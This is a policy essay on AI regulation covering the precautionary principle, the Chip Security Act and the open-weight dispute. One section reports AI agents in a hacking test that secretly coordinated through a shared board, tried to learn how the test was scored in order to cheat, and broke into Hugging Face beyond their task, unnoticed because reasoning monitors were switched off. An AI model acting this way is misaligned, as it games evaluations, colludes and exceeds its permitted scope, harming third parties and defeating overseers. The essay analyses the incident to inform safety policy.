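Relying on disputed science isn't a sign of bad faith in itself. As Druzin and colleagues note, the WTO's appeal judges have allowed governments to act in good faith on a minority opinion from "qualified and respected sources". Many researchers who warn about AI would meet that description.

Precaution can also shift the burden of proof to companies. For example, a company has to show that a drug is safe before selling it. But according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, a summary in the EU's legal database, regulators have to decide on such a shift case by case and can't extend it to all products. A regulator could reasonably make the developer of a frontier model show that the model can't carry out serious cyberattacks, but asking the same of everyone who builds a customer-service chatbot would be excessive.

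### Risks on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* (2005) that the broad version of the precautionary principle "approaches incoherence" because regulation creates risks too, so the principle rules out the same steps it seems to require. For example, delaying the release of a model that finds security flaws keeps it from attackers, but also from the programmers who would fix the flaws. People can also imagine catastrophes on both sides, so the size of a possible disaster doesn't settle whether to regulate. Unregulated AI might end humanity, while a government that controlled all AI in the name of safety might establish a permanent tyranny.

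Sunstein generally prefers cost-benefit analysis, which counts the risks on each side, but he concedes that regulators sometimes can't assign the probabilities it requires. In those cases, he suggests that they might follow *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. For the most serious risks, *Laws of Fear* proposes a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" that lets officials leave a large margin of safety without first proving that disaster is likely. They should still choose the least costly way to achieve that margin.

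*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three reasons for precautions against catastrophic harm. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much even a small chance of an enormous loss matters. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and help only in the distant future. And not knowing the odds is different from knowing that they are low. These are good reasons to distrust people who dismiss a catastrophe because it seems remote, but they don't justify trusting an official who invokes one, especially if the measure gives him power immediately.

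In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) also suggested that regulators buy an "option" when they don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is. They accept some burden now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. For instance, a government could require AI companies to report dangerous incidents and to be able to shut down their models quickly. These requirements would restrict very little now and make stricter measures easier to adopt later. But they would help little if the disaster came too fast for anyone to act.

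### Comparing two measures

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would destroy 1,000,000 units of value, so the expected loss is 1,000 units. Measure A requires every company to get an official's approval before releasing an AI model. It halves the expected loss but sacrifices 300 units, counting lost freedom as well as money. Measure B requires outside tests of only the most capable models. It cuts the expected loss by 45% and sacrifices 50 units.

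| | Cost | Loss prevented | Net benefit | Net benefit if the disaster is ten times as large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measure A | 300 | 500 | 200 | 4,700 |
| Measure B | 50 | 450 | 400 | 4,450 |
| What A adds to B | 250 | 50 | −200 | 250 |

As with the two identity-check rules for chatbots, A should be compared with B. A costs 250 more and prevents only 50 more in losses. Compared with doing nothing, A looks worthwhile, since it costs 300 and prevents a loss of 500. An official who likes A because it lets him decide which companies may release models can hide that motive by making only this second comparison.

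If the disaster would be five times as large, the two measures are equally good. If it would be ten times as large, the extra 250 adds 500 of safety, so A is better. High stakes can therefore justify a harsher measure, but only because they make a small difference in effectiveness matter more. Someone still has to show that the difference exists, because if A and B reduced the risk equally, B would be better however large the disaster was.

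The comparison also makes the judge's decision less frightening. If she strikes down A and the government adopts B instead, the public's protection falls by 50, not 500. She should be more reluctant to strike down A if the government would need years to adopt B, because the public would have neither in the meantime.

The 0.1% probability is the hardest number to defend. Suppose experts' estimates range from 0.01% to 1%. At the low end, A costs 250 more than it saves and B costs 5 more than it saves. At the high end, A is better than B by 250. A government could adopt B now, fund research into the probability, and prepare to move to A if the research finds that the probability is higher. This is Sunstein's option again, and it is attractive here because B provides most of the protection in the meantime.

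Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, gives odd results for precautions that make a disaster less likely but no smaller. The worst outcome with such a precaution is the full disaster plus the burden of the precaution, so the rule favors doing nothing. It favors a precaution only if the precaution shrinks the worst outcome or rules it out. The Anti-Catastrophe Principle is therefore more useful as a reason for a generous margin of safety than as a strict rule about worst cases.

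### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety regulators use a standard with such a margin. They forbid intolerable risks and mostly leave trivial ones alone. Anyone who creates a risk in between has to make it *as low as reasonably practicable*, which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

The EU AI Act has a similar structure, though it doesn't use that phrase. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and imposes almost no duties on most others, such as spam filters. Between these are "high-risk" systems, including many of those that screen job applicants or help run power grids. Their providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", and any remaining risk must be acceptable. The practicability standard is a more sensible reading of the first requirement than the literal one, which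 would ignore cost, since nearly any system could be made slightly safer at enormous expense.

The word "grossly" favors safety. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would never justify spending 250 for 50 of protection. Under the practicability standard, the answer depends on whether a cost of five times the benefit is grossly disproportionate. If it is, B is enough, but if the cost must be ten times the benefit to count, the company or regulator has to choose A. A high factor is reasonable when the possible harm is irreversible and the estimates are poor. But regulators should set the factor before they know which company it will burden, or they could raise it for a company they dislike.

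### Must states regulate AI?

Druzin and colleagues think that precaution does more than permit states to regulate AI. They argue that human rights law requires it:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law, which also applies outside environmental law.
2. The right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats that private companies create.
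3. A threat doesn't have to be certain or imminent to trigger this duty.
4. AI might cause human extinction, and experts disagree about how likely that is.
5. States therefore have to regulate its development.

The article's footnotes acknowledge that the first step is disputed. In 2006 a WTO panel found no authoritative international ruling that recognized precaution as a general principle, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to infer that precaution reverses the burden of proof.

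The third step relies partly on a complaint to the UN Human Rights Committee by Torres Strait Islanders, who said that Australia was failing to protect them from rising seas. The committee considered harm that was 10 to 15 years away but found no violation of the right to life, partly because there was still time to take protective measures. The committee endorsed precaution in its general comment on the right to life, but it was discussing environmental harm.

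Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't help anyone choose between A and B. The article deliberately leaves the form of regulation open, and a state's duty to protect life doesn't cancel its duty to keep restrictions on speech proportionate. The article does propose keeping AI products off the market until their potential adverse effects are "fully understood". Nobody fully understands the effects of any frontier model, so this would amount to banning them all. The proposal also goes well beyond the case-by-case approach in the EU's guidelines.

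The argument is much stronger against complete inaction. A government that refuses even to find out whether AI threatens its people's lives can hardly claim to be taking reasonable care to protect them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The break-in provided evidence about the risk that AI systems might get out of their developers' control, which skeptics had called speculative. Two staff members of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

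OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents and told each to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data. The test designers estimated that 30 to 40% of the programs couldn't be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal system. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

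The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. They recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task, but most of those on the message board joined anyway. The attack was also pointless, because the check they were trying to get around, which they had read about in a paper, wasn't in OpenAI's version of the test.

The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can escape a test environment, cooperate without permission and attack a company without being told to, but much weaker evidence that AI will cause human extinction. The agents were trying to pass a test, and METR didn't examine whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could redact the report. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, although that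 model had taken part in the attack. Still, OpenAI's account confirms the central facts, and the company had little reason to invent such an embarrassing story.

The incident most clearly supports measures that apply while companies are still testing their models. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it hadn't applied the safeguards it uses for its public products. It had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI calculated that its monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because it is based on the monitoring system OpenAI had in August, after it had studied the attack. But monitoring disrupts research much less than stopping it would, and even a less reliable monitor might have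 given people time to act.

The incident also supports rules for reporting and responding to warnings. OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One of its teams noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant that discovery was. Independent investigations would help too, since a company may not want to look hard for its own mistakes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to trace such behavior by agents to its causes in training.

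The incident doesn't support many other measures. A safety rule that applied only after a company released a model wouldn't have covered the attack, because an unreleased research model ran about 95% of the attacking agents. Age checks and limits on what chatbots tell their users address different harms. A ban on open-weight models wouldn't have prevented the attack either. OpenAI warns that open-source models will soon have comparable abilities, which is a good reason to test them. But the break-in isn't evidence about what would happen when people use them.

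Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can cite the incident as proof that developers may lose control of their models. But it doesn't show that less restrictive measures would fail, since OpenAI hadn't used the ones it already had. Supporters can fairly reply that a company that leaves its safeguards off shouldn't be relied on to prevent harm. That is a reason to make safeguards compulsory and check them before resorting to a ban.

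In this case, useful evidence arrived before a catastrophe, but nobody can count on that happening again. One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that this major warning "might be the last one we get". If so, governments that wait for a second incident before requiring monitoring would make the mistake that Vanuatu's ambassador described.

### Emergency powers

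A government that faces an actual catastrophe may be able to restrict rights more than the law ordinarily allows. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state suspend, or *derogate* from, some of its obligations during a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". Latvia and Georgia, among others, notified the UN of derogations in 2020 because of COVID-19.

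The state has to officially proclaim the emergency and tell the other parties to the treaty which obligations it is suspending and why. It may do only what the situation strictly requires, and it may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. Even then, it can't suspend some rights, including the right to life, freedom from torture and freedom of thought. Freedom of expression isn't fully protected from suspension. During an epidemic that somebody engineered with a chatbot's help, a government might therefore order companies to block all detailed answers about viruses until it knew which ones were dangerous.

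Derogation is of little use against a catastrophe that is only possible, because under the Siracusa Principles the danger must be actual or imminent, and "apprehension of potential danger" is not enough. A government could qualify if a model were disabling hospitals across the country, but not if it only predicted that a future model might. The break-in at Hugging Face was serious, but it didn't threaten the life of any nation.

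The state also has to show that ordinary restrictions wouldn't be adequate, so it must compare alternatives even in an emergency. It may have to do this within hours and with poor information. A judge should allow for that, but less as the weeks pass. If the government still blocks answers about every virus long after scientists have identified the dangerous one, the emergency no longer explains the order.

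## Criteria for judging an AI safety measure

Most disputes over AI safety measures never reach a court, but legislators, journalists and affected companies can ask the questions a judge would, often before the measure takes effect. In the list below, questions 1 to 5 concern fit and questions 6 to 8 concern purpose.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | What a bad answer shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
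| 1. Do the authors state the harm precisely enough for others to check? | The measure's text, and findings that name who might do what to whom | Nobody can tell whether the measure works or when to end it |
| 2. Is there a causal path from what the measure restricts to the harm? | Tests, incidents, or a step-by-step account that critics can attack | The measure may prevent nothing |
| 3. What does it catch needlessly, and what does it miss? | Estimates of how many harmless people it affects, and a list of other routes to the same harm | Careless drafting, or an aim that the stated harm doesn't explain |
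| 4. Did the authors examine narrower alternatives in writing? | Dated memos, impact assessments and committee reports | They may have chosen the measure before studying the problem |
| 5. Does the measure limit its own scope, duration and use of data? | Definitions, an expiry date, and rules on who may see the data | The burden can grow without anyone making a new decision |
| 6. Who is exempt, and who gains discretion? | Exemptions, waivers, and the choices that the text leaves to officials | Officials may be able to reward friends or punish critics |
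| 7. Do the timing and the record match the stated reason? | Early drafts, emails, and how officials treated similar cases before the dispute | The reason may have come after the decision |
| 8. Would the backers accept a narrower rule that prevents the harm but gives them no extra power? | Their response to amendments and offers | They may want the power for its own sake |

The questions about fit come later because they depend on the answers to the earlier ones. If officials say only that a measure will "make AI safe", nobody can trace how the things it restricts could lead to the harm, or tell which of them are harmless. It makes sense to ask them to name the harm before going on. If they still can't after several requests, they either don't know what the measure is for or don't want to say.

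For questions 4 and 7, the date of a document can matter more than its contents. A memo that compares three options is good evidence if officials chose between them a month later, but poor evidence if they had already announced their choice, as Pete Hegseth had when his staff wrote the risk memo on Anthropic.

### The narrower-rule question

Question 8 applies the counterfactual definition of pretext by offering the regulator an alternative measure. Suppose a regulator who says he is worried about hacking wants the power to suspend any chatbot that "endangers the public". A critic proposes instead that an independent laboratory run a published hacking test, and that the regulator be required to suspend every chatbot that scores above a fixed threshold. If this rule would prevent as much hacking, a regulator who cares only about hacking loses nothing by accepting it, but one who wants leverage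 over companies would lose that leverage.

A refusal means little if the narrower rule is less effective. The regulator may answer that hackers will find methods the test doesn't cover, so he needs discretion to respond. He may well be right. The critic can then offer to let him suspend a chatbot on his own judgment for 30 days, after which a court has to confirm the suspension. That would cover most surprises and give him much less long-term leverage. If he rejects every version and can't say what harm each would miss, he probably wants the discretion for its own sake.

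Refusing such an offer is stronger evidence of motive than accepting it. Suppose 80% of sincere backers would accept, but only 40% of backers with a hidden aim. The second group is then three times as likely to refuse (60% against 20%), so a refusal triples the odds of pretext, while an acceptance only halves them. Backers can also accept an amendment in public because they expect someone to remove it later, so votes and final texts are better evidence than speeches.

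Real disputes sometimes include such an offer. The GUARD Act's sponsors agreed to limit their bill to AI companions. But Hegseth designated Anthropic even though it had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

### Combining the two verdicts

The answers support separate judgments about whether the measure fits the risk and what its purpose is. Combining them into a single score would be a mistake, because it could hide that a well-meant rule is useless or that a well-designed one is meant to punish.

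| Fit | Purpose | Sensible response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | No real sign of a hidden aim | Keep the measure |
| Poor | No real sign of a hidden aim | Narrow it, and watch how its authors respond |
| Good | Strong signs of a hidden aim | Keep a general rule but take discretion away from the officials under suspicion; withdraw a penalty aimed at one company |
| Poor | Strong signs of a hidden aim | Withdraw it, and write a new measure if the harm is real |

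The third row treats general rules and individual penalties differently because they don't protect the public equally. A general rule against teaching chatbot users to grow pathogens protects the public even if its sponsor has a grudge, so scrapping it would harm the public rather than the sponsor. If officials penalize one critic and leave equally dangerous companies alone, the public gets little protection to weigh against the abuse.

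The burden of proving that a measure fits its stated safety purpose should fall on those who propose it. Critics who allege a hidden aim should have to produce the first evidence, and officials should then have to answer it, as in *Mt. Healthy*.

Poor fit is also evidence about purpose, but five drafting flaws that all come from one careless afternoon should count only once.

### Tracking exported chips

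The Chip Security Act, a bill now before the US Congress, shows how the list works in practice. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced it in May 2025. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers try to get around this by buying the chips through other countries. The bill would require companies such as Nvidia to add technology to their chips that verifies where they are, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

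The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip (bill text quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Commerce could choose among several kinds of mechanism, including inspections of the buyer's site, statements by companies, and signals from the chips.

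The bill will probably become law soon. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval congressional leaders needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. The final text wasn't yet public on December 4, so the answers below mainly concern the House committee's version.

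In the strictest option, a chip would send a signal when it comes online, and a trusted server could check its location by timing its replies. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 800 kilometers round trip, so the chip is within 400 kilometers of the server. The nearest Chinese province is almost 2,000 kilometers away. A slow reply proves much less, because it could come from a distant chip or a nearby one on a busy network.

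### Does the chip bill fit the harm?

The bill does well on the first question because illegal diversion of chips to particular countries is a precise harm that investigators can check for. Some senators describe a much vaguer harm. At a hearing on December 3, Scott spoke of a "race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senator Elizabeth Warren said more concretely that nobody wants the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States.

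Evidence of smuggling has grown since the bill was introduced. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling the company's AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send China $2.5 billion of AI chips, as *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports. By October, US officials had reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's own checks against smuggling (Dent 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*).

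Investigators are also looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that recorded $13.3 billion in contracts involving Nvidia equipment in 2024 and 2025, some of them with a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) notes that the contracts don't prove that any chips reached China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Charges don't prove guilt either. Taken together, the evidence makes large-scale smuggling likely but doesn't establish how many chips get through.

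The causal path in question 2 is plausible, though indirect. A location check lets the government detect a smuggled chip and then prosecute the buyer or refuse to license further sales, although it doesn't disable the chip. A smuggler could block the signal, but if a thousand chips stopped reporting in the same month, that would be a reason to send an inspector.

Inspections are a weaker safeguard in the House text, which calls for "periodic" ones. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, sensibly objects that a buyer who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. Commerce needs to require only one kind of mechanism, so it could choose scheduled inspections and leave smugglers plenty of opportunity to avoid detection.

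Location checks have a large gap under question 3, because a Chinese developer can rent a chip over the internet instead of smuggling it. Scott cited reports of Chinese developers renting chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A location check wouldn't flag those chips, because they are where they should be. The US government has also approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies, according to documents described in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026).

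These gaps look less suspicious because Congress and the Commerce Department are addressing them. Commerce issued rules on remote access in November, and another of the three bills would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The government would still consider sales of the older H200 case by case. Selling some chips while tracking the rest is consistent if officials want to choose which chips China gets, but it weakens any claim that every chip in China is an emergency.

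The bill covers relatively little that it doesn't need to. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* analyzed a draft that leaves out consumer hardware, so a gamer abroad wouldn't have to prove where his graphics card is. Legitimate data centers would face an extra check, and the burden would depend on which mechanism the Commerce Department chooses.

Supporters have a good answer to question 4, because tracking is itself the narrower alternative. Without it, according to CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group, the government can either restrict exports broadly or approve more of them and let many chips leak. Commerce's November rules took the broad approach, requiring a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at an American computer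 company with a hub in Malaysia, who said the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". He was happy to adopt tracking if it helped his customers get approval. But if Congress adds tracking and Commerce keeps the regional rules unchanged, these customers will have two burdens instead of one.

Another alternative is to reward whistleblowers who report illegal chip exports, as a bill the Senate passed unanimously in May 2026 would do (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). Rewards burden honest buyers less than tracking does, but they work only if an insider knows about the smuggling and is willing to report it.

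Nvidia announced on November 30 that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips. The requirement makes a law less necessary, but it doesn't bind Nvidia's competitors or cover every foreign buyer, and Nvidia could drop it once the senators lose interest.

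The House text leaves the choice between inspections and signals to Commerce, so the most important comparison of alternatives hasn't happened yet. Commerce should have to make that comparison in writing.

### Hidden access

The most serious objection to the bill falls under Question 5, on the limits to the burden. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors, or hidden ways into a system, in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then argued publicly that the chips shouldn't have backdoors or remote kill switches, because hackers could exploit them too.

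The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes a similar argument about location verification, warning that it could compromise the systems the chips power. In July 2026, China objected to the three chip bills on different grounds, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

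Both critics have an interest in the outcome, since Nvidia wants to sell chips and China wants to get them, but the danger they describe is plausible. Software that can report from inside a foreign data center is an attractive target for spies, and a buyer can't easily tell whether the software reports anything besides location.

The danger depends mostly on the design, however. Timing a chip's reply reveals roughly where the chip is, but not what it is computing. The customer can install the software knowingly, as with Fleet Intelligence, and outsiders can inspect the code if the company publishes it. A secret channel or a remote off switch would be much worse on both counts. The draft that CSIS analyzed does not require kill switches. It prohibits features that weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process, and it postpones more invasive methods, such as slowing chips down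 remotely, until after a feasibility study.

Nvidia's own decision to require location checks makes it hard to argue that every such check is unacceptably dangerous, and it weakens the objection that the technology may not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm his account.

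The bill meets the fit criterion if Commerce chooses a check that smugglers can't prepare for and the final text keeps the draft's limits on kill switches and invasive monitoring.

### Does anyone want more than tracking?

The bill exempts chips that stay in the United States, which makes sense for a rule against smuggling. It would let the Commerce Department choose the mechanism and decide what is "feasible and appropriate". An official could use this discretion to demand expensive hardware from one company and only a signed statement from another. Requiring the same mechanism for every chip of similar power would remove most of the opportunity for such unequal treatment.

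GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, three companies that develop location technology, wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill and acknowledged that they would benefit from it. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet, summarized their letter from an NBC report. As with the bootleggers, profit alone is weak evidence of pretext, and these companies were open about theirs. A rule that required one company's patented technology would be stronger evidence.

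The timing in question 7 favors the sponsors. Their bill got new attention in November 2026 because news outlets reported that Huang had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of spying for China. Reuters predicted in *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) that the allegations would help such laws pass. A critic might suspect that Congress is using the scandal to take control of an industry.

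But the bill was 18 months old by then, so the scandal can't explain why the sponsors wrote it. The House committee had approved it a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, described plans to attach it to the Senate's defense bill. The scandal may have won over some late supporters, and Scott first signaled his support only in December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

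The sponsors have also been open about their commercial hopes. A July 2025 draft of the US Congress's *Chip Security Act* (2025) opens by stating that American technology should be the foundation of the world's AI. Because that aim is declared, it isn't a pretext, though foreign governments may dislike it.

Foster has accepted a narrower rule than he first proposed. His original plan, which he described in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, would also have stopped chips from starting up if they weren't properly licensed. The House text, which he supports, omits that lock and centers on verifying whether somebody has diverted a chip. His support is fairly good evidence that he cares about smuggling, because a backer who mainly wanted control over other people's computers would have little use for a rule that only locates them.

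Foster still wants the lock. He told MIT Technology Review in November that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, under which advanced chips would need a license to operate. The stated harm explains part of this proposal, since a lock makes a stolen chip useless and a tracker only reveals the theft. But whoever issues the licenses could also disable the chips of a foreign university or a company that had offended the president. It would be useful to know whether Foster would accept a narrower version that disabled only chips an independent court had found to be smuggled.

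There is no strong evidence of a hidden aim behind the current bill. Congress should keep it and fix the parts that don't fit its stated purpose well. Foster's next bill will need its own answers to all eight questions, because an operating license is a different measure from a location check, even if both use the same chip.

### Drafting against later misuse

Legislators can't bind the people who will hold office after them, but they can make function creep slower and easier to see.

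An *expiry date* means that officials must win another vote to keep a measure, rather than opponents having to win one to end it. But renewal can become routine. When 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act were about to expire, Congress made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date is more useful if the law also specifies what evidence would justify renewal. For the chip bill, Commerce could report how many diverted chips the checks had found, how many false alarms they had raised, and what compliance had cost.

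A *purpose limit* restricts what officials may do with a power or with the data it produces. Congress could allow Commerce to use location data only to enforce export controls, and require it to delete the data after a fixed period. A later Congress can repeal such a limit with one sentence, so a technical limit, which BT's Cleanfeed lacked, is stronger. If a mechanism can measure only how long a chip takes to reply, officials who want to know what the chip is computing will have to build something new and persuade or force buyers to install it.

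*Published reasons* make later changes visible. If Commerce explains in 2027 that it chose timed signals because buyers could prepare for inspections, an official who demands full monitoring in 2030 will have to say what has changed. Officials can put any details they need to keep from smugglers, such as how many silent chips trigger an inspection, in a confidential annex for the reviewers and publish the rest.

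*Independent review* can happen before or after officials use a power. Outside engineers could test tracking software for security holes before Commerce requires it, which would address much of the worry about backdoors. A court or an inspector general could later check whether officials had used the data for any other purpose. Reviewers need access to the code and logs, and the agency they review shouldn't be able to dismiss them. If they see only what the agency chooses, their approval may make a pretext more convincing.

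These safeguards have drawbacks. A short expiry date discourages companies from investing in good tracking software, and a review before every decision could leave officials too slow to stop a shipment. In urgent cases, officials could act first and face a review within days, as long as the action ends automatically if nobody reviews it.

### How accurate is the list?

A skilled drafter who knows the eight questions can write a measure that passes most of them. He can name a precise harm, discuss three alternatives in a memo and add an expiry date that he expects Congress to extend. Answers to questions 3 and 6 are the hardest to fake, because a measure usually has to cover something, exempt somebody or grant some discretion to serve a hidden aim. But an official might adopt an entirely reasonable rule now and wait for a chance to abuse it.

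Honest officials in a hurry can fail the list, especially questions 4 and 7. A fairer test in an emergency is whether they fill in the missing answers over the next few weeks and narrow the measure as they learn more.

When the criteria flag a measure as a pretext, that is also weaker evidence than it may appear. Suppose 10 of every 100 measures are pretexts, and the criteria flag 8 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 sincere measures. Only 8 of the 26 flagged measures, or 31%, are then pretexts. If half of all measures were pretexts, the same criteria would be right about 80% of the measures they flagged. Nobody knows the real share, so a flag is a reason to demand the records and ask harder questions, but it is seldom enough to condemn a measure.

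No published study seems to have tested a list like this on AI measures. Researchers could start with older measures whose motives later came out in archives or lawsuits, such as the census question. They would ask several people to apply the list using only what the public knew on the day each measure was adopted, then compare their verdicts with what the records later revealed. They should also measure how often people agree when they answer the questions separately. The two rulings on Anthropic suggest that agreement may be low.

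Such a study would still have a biased sample. Lawsuits and archives expose clumsy pretexts more often than careful ones, so the list would probably seem better at catching pretexts than it is. Researchers could partly correct for this by asking experienced legislative drafters to write disguised measures and mixing those with sincere ones. They would then know the drafters' motives, but an invented measure has no emails, no history and no earlier cases to compare it with.

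## Limits on open-weight models and on frontier development

The Chip Security Act would require chips to report their location. Other American proposals from 2026 would go further by restricting which AI models people may use or stopping companies from building more powerful ones. Nearly every company that has taken a side has money at stake.

### The dispute over Chinese models

In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). By July 20, news outlets were reporting that the Trump administration had revived a push to ban Chinese models. One idea was to bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

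Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent talked about sanctions. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) quotes him accusing overseas developers of "stealing from our great companies" through *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. But White House adviser David Sacks had publicly championed open-weight AI (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026).

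On July 24 Nvidia published the industry's answer, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), with 25 signatories including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. They argued that open weights let small organizations build on advanced models, preserve competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They admitted that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they opposed "premature restrictions" and wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Applied strictly, that standard would rule out any precaution against a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

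OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not initially sign the letter. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI and Google had signed by July 27. By August 2 the letter had 235 signatories, according to the programmer Simon Willison's summary, *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) called Anthropic the only frontier laboratory that had declined to sign.

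The original split followed business interests closely. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips, while a company that sells closed models gains if customers can't download a rival for free. In Yandle's terms, both sides have bootleggers, so a profit motive doesn't show which side is using a pretext.

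### What Anthropic asked for

Dario Amodei replied in a statement that Anthropic published on July 27. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States has, which it could do without releasing any weights. He also feared that someone would use a capable model for a cyberattack or a biological attack. He argued that a ban on use by American businesses wouldn't help with this either, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

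Amodei supported three other measures:

- keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China
- deterring distillation on an industrial scale
- testing all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release, while exempting weaker ones

Masnick's title accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban "everything that makes [open-weight models] good". Masnick implies that the company says it opposes a ban, but that these measures would give its closed business much of the same protection. Masnick adds that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model.

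The charge is strongest on distillation, because stopping it would directly protect what Anthropic sells. Masnick regards distillation as a form of learning and finds it hypocritical for companies to object to it after training on whatever they could find, including, in Anthropic's case, pirated books. The law firm Mishcon de Reya made a similar complaint. It added that Anthropic is worried about the wrong state gaining AI capabilities, which may be sound American policy "but it is not a safety argument". The firm is right about the label, but this isn't evidence of a hidden aim, since Amodei openly puts rivalry with authoritarian states first. The two camps also share some ground on distillation, because the letter's signatories accepted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful extraction, and Amodei endorsed that wording.

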